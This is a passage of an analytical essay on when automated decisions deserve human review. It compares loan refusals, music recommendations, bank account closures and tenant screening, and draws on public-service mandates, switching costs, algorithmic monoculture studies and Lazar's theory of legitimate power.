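The formula adds up everyone's gains and losses, but the applicant bears most of the loss from a wrong refusal while the lender pays for the review. Suppose the lender earns €200 on a good loan and loses €3,000 on a bad one. On average, reviewing a contested refusal earns the lender €20 from corrected mistakes but costs it €45 in bad loans and €40 in staff time. The lender loses €65, even though the review is worth €215 when the applicant's loss is included. If these numbers are roughly right, lenders won't offer enough review unless the law or public pressure makes them.

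A more basic objection is that the sum counts errors but leaves out respect for the applicant. A review that doesn't change the refusal counts only as a €40 cost, even if the applicant badly wanted a person to hear them out. The legal scholar Jerry Mashaw, in *The Supreme Court's Due Process Calculus for Administrative Adjudication*, criticised Powell's test for concentrating on technique and neglecting questions of value. The formula also doesn't explain why the job seekers in Wang and colleagues' experiment valued human review almost equally whether error rates were high or low.

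The calculation can include respect by assigning a value to being heard by a person. If that were worth €37 to each applicant, whatever the result, reviewing every refusal would break even. But people who think lenders owe applicants respect are unlikely to agree that the obligation ends if the value is €36. Weighing the stakes can show that a review is a good use of money without settling whether people are entitled to one for some other reason.

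### What a recommendation is worth to a musician

The three cents in the table were the listener's loss. A recommendation also affects the musician who made the song and those whose songs the software passed over.

UNSW BusinessThink's *How playlists shape music streaming revenue and demand* describes a study by the marketing researchers Nils Wlömert, Dominik Papies and Harald van Heerde. They found 200,455 cases on Spotify of a song joining a single playlist and later leaving it, and compared each song's plays with those of a similar song. Joining a playlist raised plays by 8.5% on average. A place on one of the most-followed fifth of playlists brought in about $1,997 over 90 days, compared with $77 for the least-followed fifth. Songs with little previous exposure gained the most in percentage terms. Van Heerde warns that an artist would suffer severe financial consequences if Spotify dropped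 them from its playlists. The study covered curated playlists, so it measures the value of exposure but not how a personalised recommender distributes it.

Recommenders distribute that exposure very unequally. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) tested a model from Deezer on a set of Spotify playlists and found a Gini coefficient of 0.87, where 0 means everyone gets an equal share and 1 means a single recipient gets everything. Songs that were common in the training data made up a disproportionate share of the recommendations, while many rare ones were never recommended. An artist who gets no early exposure may never build the audience that would lead the software to recommend them.

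Some groups of musicians do worse than others. Researchers writing in The Conversation found that a widely used algorithm was more likely to pick music by men than by women. *Is Spotify's AI 'killing' Australian music?* (Malik and Morrow, 2026) analysed 2.27 million tracks and 5,000 playlists from seven English-speaking countries. AI-made playlists used only a quarter as many different tracks as human-edited ones, and they favoured established artists, many of them American. The study, commissioned by an Australian music development agency, found no evidence for an earlier report's conclusion that AI was "killing" Australian music, but found that AI made it harder for less-established artists to break through.

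Music recommendations have real stakes for musicians, but it doesn't follow that a person should choose the songs. One play earns roughly $0.006, so counting the musician's income barely changes the value of reviewing a single recommendation. The musician's loss comes from a pattern across hundreds of thousands of plays, which a reviewer looking at one listener's next song wouldn't notice. There are also too many uploads to review individually. Streaming services receive more than 120,000 tracks a day, and spending five minutes on each would take more than 10,000 hours of work.

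Human choice has a mixed record too. Malik and Morrow's human editors used a wider range of music than the software did. But on radio, where people have traditionally picked the songs, the top 1% of new releases get 99.99% of plays, according to figures cited in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*.

A change to the ranking can help many musicians at once. *Opening the Black Box* (2025) uses, as a baseline for comparison, a method that divides a track's predicted score by 1 + α × popularity. The most popular track has a popularity of 1, and the designer chooses α. With α at 0.5, a hit with a score of 0.90 and a popularity of 1 falls to 0.60. An obscure track with a score of 0.80 and a popularity of 0.05 falls only to 0.78, so it now ranks above the hit. The listener may like the obscure track a little less, and the service has to decide how large a difference is acceptable. An outside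 auditor could then check whether lesser-known artists, or women, get more exposure.

Musicians can't rely on listeners to demand such checks. In *Recommender systems, representativeness, and online music* (2025), a study of Italian listeners, people mentioned gender when they talked about music but showed little awareness that recommenders under-represent women.

A musician has a better claim to human review when a service makes a decision about them in particular. Suppose software removes a song from a major playlist because it mistakes the song for a copy of another. The musician might lose about $2,000 over three months. If the other numbers are the same as for the contested loan, with the costs in dollars, a review on request is worth about $130. The reviewer can look for a factual mistake, as a loan officer can. If a musician merely thinks their song deserved a higher place, the reviewer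 has much less to check.

### Small losses that add up

Small losses can also add up for the listener. Someone who hears 20 recommended songs a day, 30% of them bad, loses about €66 a year at three cents per bad song. Having a person review each song still isn't sensible. But for a service with 4 million such listeners, the total loss is about €260 million a year, so a design change that prevents 1% of the bad choices is worth €2.6 million a year. The service pays for that change once, while a human reviewer would have to assess every song.

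Some effects appear only when many decisions are taken together. *Who Gets Heard?* (2025) argues that recommenders reinforce exposure to familiar music and gradually narrow listeners' tastes. A listener who has never heard the alternatives may see no reason to complain.

Prices are a more serious example. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, warns that many small decisions can together have large effects, for instance if software consistently charges certain groups more. A €2 surcharge is hardly worth an appeal, but 200 of them a year cost the customer €400. A person reviewing one purchase would see only a €2 difference with some plausible business reason, so an auditor has to compare prices across many customers to find the pattern. Zuiderveen Borgesius favours sector-specific rules because the problems differ between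 sectors.

The ICO also says that decisions with little effect on most people may be significant for people at risk, such as children. It gives the example of recommendations that push teenagers towards unhealthy eating because profiling has found them more susceptible. It also describes a game that profiles children as they play and offers them personalised advantages to keep them playing. If an organisation can't reliably identify the people who would be badly affected, the ICO says it should apply the legal safeguards to all the decisions.

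That rule is cautious, and it could be expensive if it meant offering human review to millions of people who don't need it. It also might not protect the children, who are unlikely to appeal against an offer they enjoy. A ban on using such profiles to keep children playing would protect them without anyone having to request a review, and a regulator could enforce it by inspecting the game's design.

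## What a public-service mandate is, and whether banks have one

Being refused a car loan does an applicant the same harm whether the lender is a national bank or a small finance company. Many people still feel that the bank should be more accountable, because the state licenses it, insures its deposits and rescues it in a crisis. If they are right, what an applicant can demand depends on the kind of institution making the decision as well as on the stakes.

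A *public-service mandate* is a duty to serve the public, not only the paying customers a firm would choose. A law may impose the duty, or a firm may accept it as part of a licence or charter. A bakery has no such mandate. It can't turn customers away because of their race, but it can move to a richer district or stop selling bread, and its old customers have no claim against it. A water company does have a mandate, so it can't abandon a poor district in the same way.

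### Public authorities, contractors and licensed firms

A public authority such as a benefits agency has the clearest mandate, because it exists to serve the public. The justices who decided Eldridge's case all accepted that the state owed him a hearing before it ended his benefits permanently, but they disagreed about whether he should have had it before the payments stopped.

A private body can also carry out a public task on the state's behalf. In Britain, private garages test whether cars are roadworthy, and the owner of an older car needs a pass to keep driving it. The garage applies the state's standards and decides with the state's authority, so it should have the same duties to the owner as a government inspector would, such as giving a reason for a fail and offering a way to appeal. Otherwise governments could avoid these duties by hiring contractors.

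An electricity supplier differs from the garage. It sells a product for its own profit and at its own risk, but people can't do without the product, and the supplier's licence obliges it to serve customers it might rather avoid. Banks most resemble the electricity supplier, though some scholars would place them closer to the garage.

### What the state does for banks

In the United States, the founders of a new bank must apply for a charter. Regulators examine their competence, integrity and capital, and consider whether the bank will help meet its community's needs. The legal scholars Hockett and Omarova (2016) point out in *"Special," Vestigial, or Visionary?* that regulators grant only a limited number of charters, which protects existing banks from some competition.

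The state also backs bank deposits. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) normally insures them up to $250,000. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, officials overrode that cap and protected all its depositors. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, opened an emergency lending facility for other banks, and the Treasury backed it with $25 billion. In *Rebuilding Banking Law*, Menand and Ricks (2023) count this as the fourth extraordinary intervention in fifteen years to prevent a financial collapse.

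Banks also control most people's access to payments. Wages, rent and card payments move between bank accounts. The central bank runs systems through which banks settle with each other at full value, so a dollar at one bank is worth the same as a dollar at another.

The least familiar privilege is the power to create money. When a bank lends a baker $10,000, it adds $10,000 to the baker's account rather than taking the money out of anyone's savings. It records the loan as an asset and the new balance as a debt to the baker, who can spend that balance like any other money. If the baker then pays $1,000 in rent to a landlord who uses another bank, the first bank has to settle with the second, and it can borrow if it runs short. The central bank supplies the reserves that banks need for this, because otherwise interest rates between banks would rise above its target or payments would fail.

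In *The Finance Franchise* (2016), Hockett and Omarova conclude that the bank is lending out the public's credit. They compare the public to a franchisor and banks to franchisees that profit from distributing that credit. On this view, a bank somewhat resembles the garage. But the central bank doesn't assess the baker, and the bank's shareholders take the first loss if the baker defaults. The bank therefore has a better claim to decide whom to trust than a contractor who applies somebody else's rules at no risk.

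### A right to an account but not to a loan

EU law treats accounts and loans differently. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2014/92/EU* (2014) requires member states to ensure that anyone legally resident in the EU, including asylum seekers and people with no fixed address, can open and use a basic payment account. Not every bank has to offer one, as long as enough banks do. The account must cover cash withdrawals, direct debits, card payments and transfers, and it must be free or carry a reasonable fee.

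A bank has ten business days to open the account or refuse. It must refuse if opening the account would break the rules against money laundering, and national law may add a few other grounds, such as the person already having an account. A bank that refuses must normally give the specific reason at once, in writing and free of charge. It must also explain how to complain and how to reach the regulator and an independent dispute body. Once the account is open, the bank can close it only on limited grounds, such as deliberate illegal use or two years without a transaction.

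None of this gives anyone a right to borrow. Member states may allow banks to offer an overdraft with a basic account, and may cap its size, but they don't have to. It makes sense to treat accounts and loans differently. A bank can offer an account to almost anyone because a customer who can spend only what is in it exposes the bank to little risk of loss, but a bank that lends money loses it if the borrower doesn't repay.

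The directive's rules on access also don't require a person to make the decision. A bank could let software refuse an application and still comply, provided the refusal letter gave the true reason and the right contact details. Article 22 of the GDPR might then entitle the applicant to human review, but that right comes from data protection law, which also applies to companies with no public mandate.

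### When a bank closes an account

Britain kept the basic account after leaving the EU, and the government designates the banks that must offer it. Until recently, though, the payment rules didn't require a bank to say why it was closing an ordinary account. HM Treasury's *Explanatory Memorandum* (2025) to a change in those rules reports evidence that customers were unlikely to understand the reasons for a closure. Some also received less than the standard two months' notice.

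The new rules, HM Treasury's *The Payment Services and Payment Accounts (Contract Termination) (Amendment) Regulations 2025* (2025), took effect on 28 April 2026 (Regulation Tomorrow, *In a nutshell new termination provisions for PSR contracts*, 2026). For open-ended contracts made on or after that date, a bank must give 90 days' notice and an explanation specific enough for the customer to understand why it is closing the account. It must also tell the customer how to complain to the bank and about any right to go to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and financial firms. Many customers still have older contracts, which keep the two-month minimum notice period and carry no new right to reasons.

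The exceptions matter most for automated decisions. A bank need not give notice under these rules if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that someone has used the account in connection with a serious crime. The Treasury's first draft required reasonable *belief*, but the industry objected that this would be too hard to meet. Banks use software to look for suspicious payments, so a customer whose legitimate payments look like fraud may lose the account without learning why, even though that customer needs the explanation more than most.

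The Treasury expects the new rules to cost payment firms £76.1 million over ten years, mainly to update their policies and systems. The rules don't require a person to decide on a closure. Such a requirement would presumably have cost much more, since firms would have to pay people to read the files.

The United States has no general federal right to a bank account. The American debate about "debanking", the refusal or closure of accounts for reasons that customers consider unfair, has mostly concerned politics. In October 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, reported on the nine largest banks it oversees. According to Compliance Week's *OCC report on 'debanking' at nine largest US banks* (2026), the OCC found that they had used reputation-risk policies to deny services because of people's social, political or religious views, or because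 of lawful business activities. Compliance Week's *Banking experts see Trump's fingerprints on OCC's 'debanking' report* (2026) says that banking experts saw political motives in the report. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has also promised to act against discriminatory debanking, though limits on its authority may hinder it, according to Law360's *CFPB's Debanking Push Puts Enforcement Reset To The Test*.

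Knight and Mitchell's *Private Policies and Public Power* recounts that in June 2019 Bank of America announced it would stop doing business with companies that run private prisons. A human decision would do little to settle a prison company's dispute with the bank. People at the bank had already chosen the policy, and an employee who reviewed the company's file would have found that the policy applied. The company's complaint was that a bank shouldn't refuse a lawful business on such grounds.

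### A duty to lend to a community

The Community Reinvestment Act of 1977 is the closest US law comes to a duty to lend. It has regulators assess how well each insured bank meets the credit needs of its whole community, including poorer neighbourhoods, within the limits of safe banking. Regulators take this record into account when the bank applies to merge or open a branch. Menand and Ricks describe this as an indirect sanction and propose letting regulators intervene directly.

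The Act doesn't entitle any particular applicant to a loan. Even under Menand and Ricks's plan, which treats banks as public utilities and would require them to open an account for anyone who asks, banks would still set their lending standards and decide on individual applications.

A duty to a community can cover problems that individual complaints wouldn't reveal. In 1994 the US government accused Chevy Chase Bank of considering the racial composition of neighbourhoods when deciding where to market its loans, and of avoiding African-American areas. The case ended in a consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce. Many of the people affected had presumably never applied, so loan officers had no refusals to reconsider in their cases.

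What the duty requires can also change with the government, though the Act itself is still law. By July 2026 the OCC and the FDIC had proposed new rules under the Act. Officials said the rules would better match requirements to a bank's size and stop money from being "diverted to activist causes", according to Law360's *OCC, FDIC Unveil Bid To Rewrite Community Lending Rules*. *Federal agencies reverse Biden-era credit guidance* (Volkova, 2026) reports that in August seven federal agencies withdrew 2022 guidance that had encouraged special credit programmes for underserved communities.

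### The argument from privilege

Someone who thinks a bank owes its customers more than a bakery does could argue as follows:

1. The public gives banks valuable privileges.
2. In return, banks owe everyone access on fair terms.
3. Whoever owes a person access owes them reasons and a hearing when refusing it.
4. So a refused customer may demand reasons and a hearing from a bank.

The second premise has a long history. English judges held that innkeepers and common carriers, who transported goods for the public, had to serve all comers at a reasonable price. In *Munn v. Illinois* (1877), the US Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to Chicago's grain warehouses, which stood between the farms of the Midwest and the markets of the East. Illinois had capped the warehouses' charges, and the owners objected that the state was interfering with private property. Chief Justice Waite answered that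 people who put their property to a use in which the public has an interest must accept some public control. Menand and Ricks quote a 1911 Kansas judgment that used the central phrase of *Munn* to describe banking as "affected with a public interest".

*Munn* supports a duty to offer fair terms better than a duty to give a hearing, since the case was about prices. The Court didn't consider whether a warehouse had to explain why it turned a farmer away.

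### Are the privileges special?

A bank could reply that other companies have privileges too. The law limits shareholders' liability, so they don't have to pay an ordinary company's debts themselves. Hockett and Omarova treat this as a public privilege, and note that American states once granted corporate charters one at a time, for public purposes. They would like to revive some of that thinking for companies in general. But if every company with limited liability holds a public franchise, then so does a music streaming service, and the first premise no longer distinguishes the bank from the recommender.

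The difference between banks and streaming services has to be one of degree, but it is large. Banks have access to emergency lending from central banks and state guarantees for their customers' deposits, and streaming services have no comparable support.

Banks can also say that they pay for deposit insurance. In 2023 the FDIC expected the failure of First Republic Bank to cost the insurance fund $13 billion, which it would recover through charges on all banks. These charges weaken the argument that banks owe the public something in return, but they don't defeat it, because private insurers couldn't offer the same protection. Depositors trust the guarantee because they expect the government to step in if the fund runs short.

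A bigger problem is that the argument doesn't cover much of lending. According to Menand and Ricks, chartered banks and similar institutions held only 33% of US loans in 2023. Finance companies also lend, without a bank's charter or insured deposits. If a borrower's claim to a hearing rested only on the bank's privileges, two people with the same income and the same mistake on their credit file would have different rights depending on where they applied.

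### Freedom of contract

In *Munn*, Justice Field dissented in defence of private property. He thought that if a legislature could set the price of storing grain, it could set the price of almost anything. A bank might similarly say that nobody has to become its customer and that it doesn't have to accept everyone who asks.

Field's own reasoning makes this a weak defence for banks. He accepted that the state could regulate an owner's charges if it had given the owner a privilege that made the property more valuable. He thought the warehouse owners had received no such privilege, but banks have received several, so they can't easily present themselves as purely private businesses.

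Banks could still question which duties they agreed to. Until 1991, US law required the OCC to consider "public convenience and necessity", the usual test for a utility, before it chartered a bank. The OCC had already relaxed that policy in 1980 because it thought the market was normally the best regulator. A bank that opened after Congress deleted the test could fairly say that it had accepted only the duties in its charter and in banking law, not others that its critics added later. The argument from privilege gives lawmakers a good reason to impose duties on banks, but it is less clear that banks already owe duties that no law has set out.

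### The duty to lend prudently

Lending to everyone who asks would be reckless, and depositors and the public would eventually pay for it. In *The Right to Credit*, the philosopher Meyer defends a right to borrow that is meant to avoid this problem. He bases it on private property rather than on the privileges of banks.

A baker with a good plan and no savings may live in a city full of money, but the law forbids him to use it, and the state enforces that law. Meyer holds that a rule backed by force is legitimate only if nobody subject to it could reasonably reject it. The baker can't reasonably reject a rule just because he would be better off under another, since nearly any rule leaves someone worse off than they might have been. There must be an alternative that eases his complaint without giving others an equally serious one. Abolishing private property may fail that test, since it could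 make everyone poorer or less free. Meyer thinks that keeping private property and adding a right to credit passes it.

The right to a loan needs limits. One baker would earn enough over the years to repay a loan but lacks the cash to start, while another would never attract enough customers. A bank that keeps lending to the second baker, perhaps because her father is the mayor, removes the discipline that makes a market economy work. Banks can't tell the two apart with certainty, so Meyer limits the right to people whom a lender has good grounds to consider creditworthy. The state should help others become creditworthy, for example by giving young adults some starting capital. The duty falls on the state first, and banks carry out part of it as a condition of their "license to operate".

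Meyer argues that a right to credit for the creditworthy would go beyond what banks already offer, because a bank aims to profit on its whole portfolio, which doesn't require it to judge each applicant correctly. It may turn down ten people even though it knows six of them would repay.

The applicant who scored 588 shows how much this could change. If, as before, the lender earns €200 on a good loan and loses €3,000 on a bad one, it breaks even when 15 borrowers repay for each one who defaults, which on the invented scale means a score of about 603. At 588, about 11.5 repay for each default, and the lender would lose about €56 per loan on average. Prudence seems to justify the refusal, but the lender would break even if it charged this group about €61 more in interest and the higher price caused no extra defaults. Meyer thinks banks should lend to creditworthy people at "reasonable rates",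 but doesn't say exactly which rates are reasonable.

Applicants who score between 604 and 619 have a stronger complaint. The lender would expect to make money on their loans, before overheads, but turns them down because it has set its cut-off at 620 to earn a larger margin. If Meyer is right, the lender should have to justify that margin for the whole group, since nothing about any one applicant explains where the cut-off lies.

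Other philosophers may reject Meyer's starting point. They might think that private property can be legitimate even if no one has a right to credit, or that the state should give the baker money so that he needn't borrow it. The more modest conclusion that a lender with a public role should judge applicants carefully and on relevant grounds doesn't depend on Meyer's whole theory.

### Fairness without a human

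The third premise is plausible when a provider may refuse people only for certain reasons. A bakery that may turn down an order for almost any reason has little to explain. But when a bank must open a basic account unless a listed exception applies, an applicant it refuses needs to know the reason to tell whether the exception really applies. The applicant also needs a way to reply, since the bank may have the facts wrong. If the bank didn't have to give reasons or hear a reply, it could very easily evade its duty to provide access.

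It doesn't follow that a human must give the reasons or hear the reply. Meyer calls it poor practice to refuse people only because they have no credit history when a case-by-case assessment would show they are creditworthy. Software could help make that assessment. International Banker describes how it can turn twelve months of bank transactions into measures such as average income, how much that income varies, and what is left after essential spending. A self-employed designer with uneven earnings and healthy savings might do better with such software than with a hurried loan officer. If the duty is to judge creditworthiness well, the bank should use whichever method does that.

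Human involvement doesn't guarantee a fair hearing either, because a reviewer who assumes that the software is right adds very little. The Post Office, a state-owned company with an obvious public mandate, prosecuted hundreds of people who ran its branches in Britain after its Horizon accounting software wrongly reported missing money. People investigated those cases and decided to prosecute. The law professor Subhajit Basu, quoted in the International Bar Association's *Fintech*, says that the branch managers had no effective way to contest the system's outputs and that there were no tamper-proof records to analyse.

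In practice, a customer who pursues a complaint may eventually reach a person, who in Britain may work for the Financial Ombudsman Service rather than the bank. This meets the demand for a hearing reasonably well, though the account will already have closed if the dispute outlasts the notice period. Anyone who says a human should make the original decision needs a further premise about something people can do, or owe each other, that software can't provide.

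### A broadcaster with a mandate, a landlord without one

The BBC, Britain's public broadcaster, has a public-service mandate at least as clear as any bank's. Its royal charter requires it to serve all audiences, and it gets most of its money from a licence fee that households pay. Its app, BBC Sounds, recommends some of the radio, podcasts and music mixes it offers.

A listener who gets a dull recommendation on BBC Sounds loses no more than one who gets it from a commercial service. If a public-service mandate were enough to justify a human decision, the BBC would have to let licence-fee payers ask a person to choose their next mix. Almost nobody thinks it should, and the mandate is itself a reason not to, because paying for individual choices would leave less money for programmes that serve everyone.

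The mandate does affect what listeners can reasonably ask about the service as a whole, such as whether the recommender keeps sending people music they already know or neglects musicians from Wales. A commercial service could answer that it plays what keeps subscribers paying, but the BBC needs a better answer. A listener who dislikes the BBC's answer can complain to the BBC and then to Ofcom, the broadcasting regulator. Like the duty under the Community Reinvestment Act, the BBC's duty is mainly to the public and doesn't entitle anyone to a particular outcome.

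Suppose a private landlord owns one flat and uses software to screen tenants. The landlord has no charter, no public money and no duty to house whoever applies. If the software rejects a family because it confuses one of them with somebody who was evicted for not paying rent, they may lose a home they could afford. They could complain that the landlord treated them badly on the basis of a falsehood, and that complaint would be just as strong if the landlord were a housing authority.

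Employers are similar. Private employers generally have no mandate to employ the public, but the job seekers in Wang and colleagues' study still wanted a human involved, and the GDPR's rules on automated decisions cover private employers too. People can therefore have a claim to human review, or at least to have a mistake corrected, even when the decision-maker has no public-service mandate.

Field used housing to attack the majority in *Munn*. He wrote that the public had at least as great an interest in homes as in grain warehouses, so if the state could control the price of one, it could control the price of the other. He meant this as a warning, but many governments have since regulated rents and evictions, and few people now find that absurd. The importance of a home can justify imposing duties on a landlord even when the state has given the landlord no special privilege.

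The landlord still has freedoms that a provider with a mandate lacks. The landlord may choose between two reliable families by who can move in sooner or who applied first, and owes the other family no detailed justification. A bank that must offer basic accounts has to serve every eligible applicant unless it can show that an exception applies.

A public-service mandate is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a claim to a human decision. It strengthens a claim when the stakes are already serious, especially where the law entitles each person to the service, as with a basic bank account. For loans, a mandate supports a claim to a careful assessment on relevant grounds, but much less clearly a claim to have a loan officer decide.

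A public-service mandate also helps us decide who should pay for a review that is worthwhile overall but loses the lender money, as with the contested refusals in the earlier example. A bank that has accepted public support in exchange for serving the public can't so easily ignore the applicant's loss when it weighs whether to offer a review.

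## Whether the person can refuse or go elsewhere

*Exit* is the ability of the person affected by a decision to refuse a service or get it elsewhere without too much expense or trouble. People who have it can often deal with a bad automated decision themselves, without a reviewer or a regulator. For example, if a refused borrower gets the same loan from another lender the next morning, it makes little difference to them that the first lender was a chartered bank.

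Almost everyone has exit on paper. No law forces anyone to keep a bank account, and a tenant who dislikes a landlord's screening software is free to live somewhere else. Whether that freedom is worth anything depends on what switching costs and on how likely the next provider is to decide differently. Let L be the loss from a wrong decision, as before, K the cost of switching, and q the chance that the next provider repeats the mistake. Trying one other provider then gains the person, on average,

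(1 − q)·L − K

Suppose a wrongly refused applicant stands to lose €3,000, and another application costs €50 in time and trouble. If the second lender repeats the mistake 10% of the time, applying there is worth €2,650 on average. If it always repeats the mistake, the applicant loses another €50. The value of being able to apply elsewhere therefore depends on how often other lenders repeat the mistake, not just on how many lenders there are.

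### Leaving a music service and leaving the banks

A listener can reject a recommendation and keep using the music service, but a borrower can't get a loan by rejecting the bank's refusal. If the recommendations stay bad, the listener can move to a competitor, though they will have to rebuild some playlists and put up for a while with recommendations that aren't based on their taste. They can also give up streaming and listen to the radio.

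Bank customers can switch too, and may find it easy. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) describes switching banks as informal redress, like asking another doctor for a second opinion. But giving up banks altogether is much harder than giving up streaming, because someone with no account needs an employer who pays in cash and a landlord who accepts it.

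Leaving can also come too late to help. If fraud software freezes a customer's account, they can apply for a basic account elsewhere, but in the EU the new bank may take ten business days to open it, and the frozen money stays at the old bank. Moving protects the customer from the old bank's future mistakes, but they still need someone there who can release the money.

### Ten lenders and one score

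Being able to apply elsewhere protects people less when lenders make the same mistakes. Suppose that ten lenders each wrongly refuse 10% of creditworthy applicants, and that a creditworthy person applies to all ten. If the lenders make their mistakes independently, the chance that all ten refuse that person is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If all ten use the same score and cut-off, the chance is one in ten, because they all refuse the same people.

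Real lenders probably fall in between. They may use different models but read the same credit bureau file. In the third row of the table, 2% of applicants have a mistake in their file that makes every lender refuse them, and the lenders make their other mistakes independently.

| How the lenders make mistakes | Wrong refusals by each lender | People refused by all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 1,000 | Almost certainly none |
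| All use one score | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| A shared file causes a fifth of the mistakes | 1,000 | About 200 |

An auditor who checked one lender at a time would find the same error rate in all three cases.

In the third case, a creditworthy applicant also learns something about their chances elsewhere from each refusal. After one refusal, there is a 20% chance that the shared file is the cause. After two, the chance is 75%, and after three, 97%. A fourth application is therefore nearly pointless, and the applicant needs someone to correct the file.

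Every lender can turn down the same person even if they haven't all bought the same model. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) proposes that automated systems which share components will produce more uniform outcomes. It uses the term "systemic failure" for when every company turns down the same job candidate.

The philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman made the best-known argument that this repetition is a wrong in itself. A lender whose software refuses people for a pointless reason, such as an accident in its training data, mostly harms its own business, because those people can apply to another lender. If most lenders adopt that software, the same people lose access to credit. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) explains that Creel and Hellman consider such exclusion unfair even when the software is accurate overall. The paper calls a shared model a bottleneck because it can block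 many of a person's opportunities at once. The people it excludes may not belong to any group that discrimination law protects, so a check for bias against women or ethnic minorities might miss them.

### Evidence that the same people fail everywhere

Toups and colleagues tested the idea on commercial systems for recognising speech, facial expressions and the sentiment of a text. On one set of spoken commands, three companies' systems made errors on 22%, 26% and 47% of the recordings. If these errors had been independent, all three systems would have failed on about 2.7% of recordings, but they all failed on 12.9%. The same pattern held in all eleven datasets. When one company improved its system, cases that both competitors also got wrong made up 27% of the errors it could have fixed but only about 10% of the improvement. Competition between the companies therefore did little for people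 whom every system failed.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 4 million applications to 156 employers that all used software from one vendor, pymetrics. Applicants played online games meant to measure traits such as willingness to take risks and processing speed, and a model for each job recommended them or didn't. Employers typically rejected anyone the software didn't recommend, without a person looking at the application.

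Among people who applied for four jobs, 10% got no recommendation. If each job had rejected people independently at the average rate of 41.8%, the figure would have been about 3%. Among people who applied for ten jobs, 4% got none, compared with about one in 6,000 by the same rough calculation. The researchers' baseline, which uses each job's actual rejection rate, also predicted fewer people rejected everywhere than they found. They then looked at an earlier experiment in which other researchers had sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies that didn't share one screening system. In that experiment, the number of applicants rejected everywhere was very close to what they predicted by assuming independent decisions.

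One reason for the pattern is that pymetrics let people take its tests only once every 330 days, so a poor result could count against an applicant with one employer after another for most of a year. But some applicants may have failed everywhere because they suited none of the jobs, and the study doesn't measure whether the tests predict good work. To check whether these people had applied for the wrong jobs, the researchers ran 939 applicants through 495 models, and at least 52 models recommended each applicant. Applicants could therefore go elsewhere, but it could take many applications. An applicant choosing among plausible jobs would have needed 25 applications to be 99.9% sure of one recommendation, compared with 10 if the models had been independent, and a recommendation only gets the application in front of a recruiter.

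Neither study measured lending. Lenders that rely on the same credit bureau files could easily make the same mistakes, but it is unclear how often they do.

### Does a shared model exclude more people?

Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that the worry about exclusion is mostly mistaken. If two firms each hire one of three candidates using the same ranking, the first firm takes the top candidate and the second takes the runner-up. If they use different rankings, they still hire two people and leave one without a job. When the number of jobs is fixed, sharing a model changes who misses out but not how many people do. Hedden and Raghavan expect roughly the same of credit, since lenders have a fixed amount of money to lend.

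They concede that a shared model excludes more people if every firm accepts anyone above a fixed threshold, as the ten-lender example assumes. That assumption seems fairly realistic for consumer loans in the short run. A lender with a cut-off of 620 doesn't turn away someone who scores 640 just because it has already lent to other people.

Over a longer period their objection is stronger, because independent lenders also make independent mistakes in the applicant's favour. If each of the ten wrongly accepts 10% of the people who can't repay, someone who can't repay and tries them all has a 65% chance of getting a loan, compared with 10% under one shared score. Lenders that kept lending to such borrowers would raise their cut-offs, and some creditworthy applicants would again be unable to get a loan, so variety among lenders helps less than the table suggests.

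It also matters whether the same people are excluded every year, not just how many. Hedden and Raghavan reply that any decent algorithm will change its rankings as people gain qualifications or perform better at work. That helps people who can improve, but it doesn't help a borrower whose file shows someone else's missed payment, which stays there however carefully the borrower behaves.

One advantage of a shared file is that a single correction can fix ten decisions. Human review may therefore do more good at the bureau than at any of the lenders. A loan officer who overrides the score helps with one loan, but the mistake stays in the file that the other nine lenders use.

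The officer may still be useful if the bureau won't listen to the applicant. An officer who reads bank statements instead of the score can make different mistakes from the software, which gives the applicant a real second chance. Different software could do this too, and human decision-makers aren't fully independent of each other either. Hedden and Raghavan cite evidence that hiring managers tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate people with foreign accents. A candidate with a foreign accent may therefore face the same prejudice at ten firms that share no software.

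### Power over people who can't leave

Borrowers don't choose a credit bureau and can't switch to another one. Some philosophers think this changes what the bureau owes them, even if its scores are accurate.

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, defines power as being able to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when they can't do the same to you. Governments have this power, but companies can have it too. Lazar's example is COMPAS, a secret scoring tool that US courts use when deciding whom to detain before trial. The head of the firm that makes it could tell the engineers to adopt a different understanding of fairness, and bail decisions would change across dozens of jurisdictions. Previously, such a change could only have come through legislation or the courts.

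Lazar argues that good results alone don't normally justify such power. Those who hold it must also use it within known limits, apply consistent rules, and let the people affected or their representatives challenge it. They must also have the right to hold it, which Lazar thinks comes from authorisation by the people subject to it, typically through democratic processes. An exceptionally important aim can override these requirements, but competence can't replace them, so a bureau that scored everyone perfectly would still need authorisation.

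Lazar derives a *publicity requirement* from this. Reasonably competent members of the community must be able to tell whether the powerful are meeting these standards, because otherwise they can't hold them to the standards. If a government treated everyone justly but in complete secrecy, its citizens couldn't check its conduct, and they would no longer have any power over it to balance its power over them. So when the powerful use software to make decisions, they must be able to explain the software.

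Lazar regards this as a duty to the political community as a whole, whereas Kate Vredenburgh defends an individual's right to an explanation from institutions that people can't realistically avoid. Lazar's argument supports published rules and outside inspection of a credit bureau more directly than a conversation between a loan officer and a borrower. It also requires that people facing an adverse decision can see the evidence and mount a defence. But software could provide the evidence, and Lazar doesn't show that only a human could hear the defence.

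Jake Stone and Brent Mittelstadt, in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024), complain that writers on automated decisions often confuse legitimacy with public acceptance, or with virtues such as accuracy and fairness. They also doubt that the usual philosophical accounts of state legitimacy, which rest on consent, public reason or democratic authorisation, can simply be applied to automated systems. That is a problem for Lazar, because almost no private company has put its use of a scoring model to a vote.

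A company might answer that its users authorised it when they signed up. This is more convincing when users can easily leave. A listener who stays with a music service although three others cost about the same has plausibly accepted its way of choosing songs. A borrower has not consented to a credit bureau in the same way, because refusing to deal with it would mean giving up most loans.

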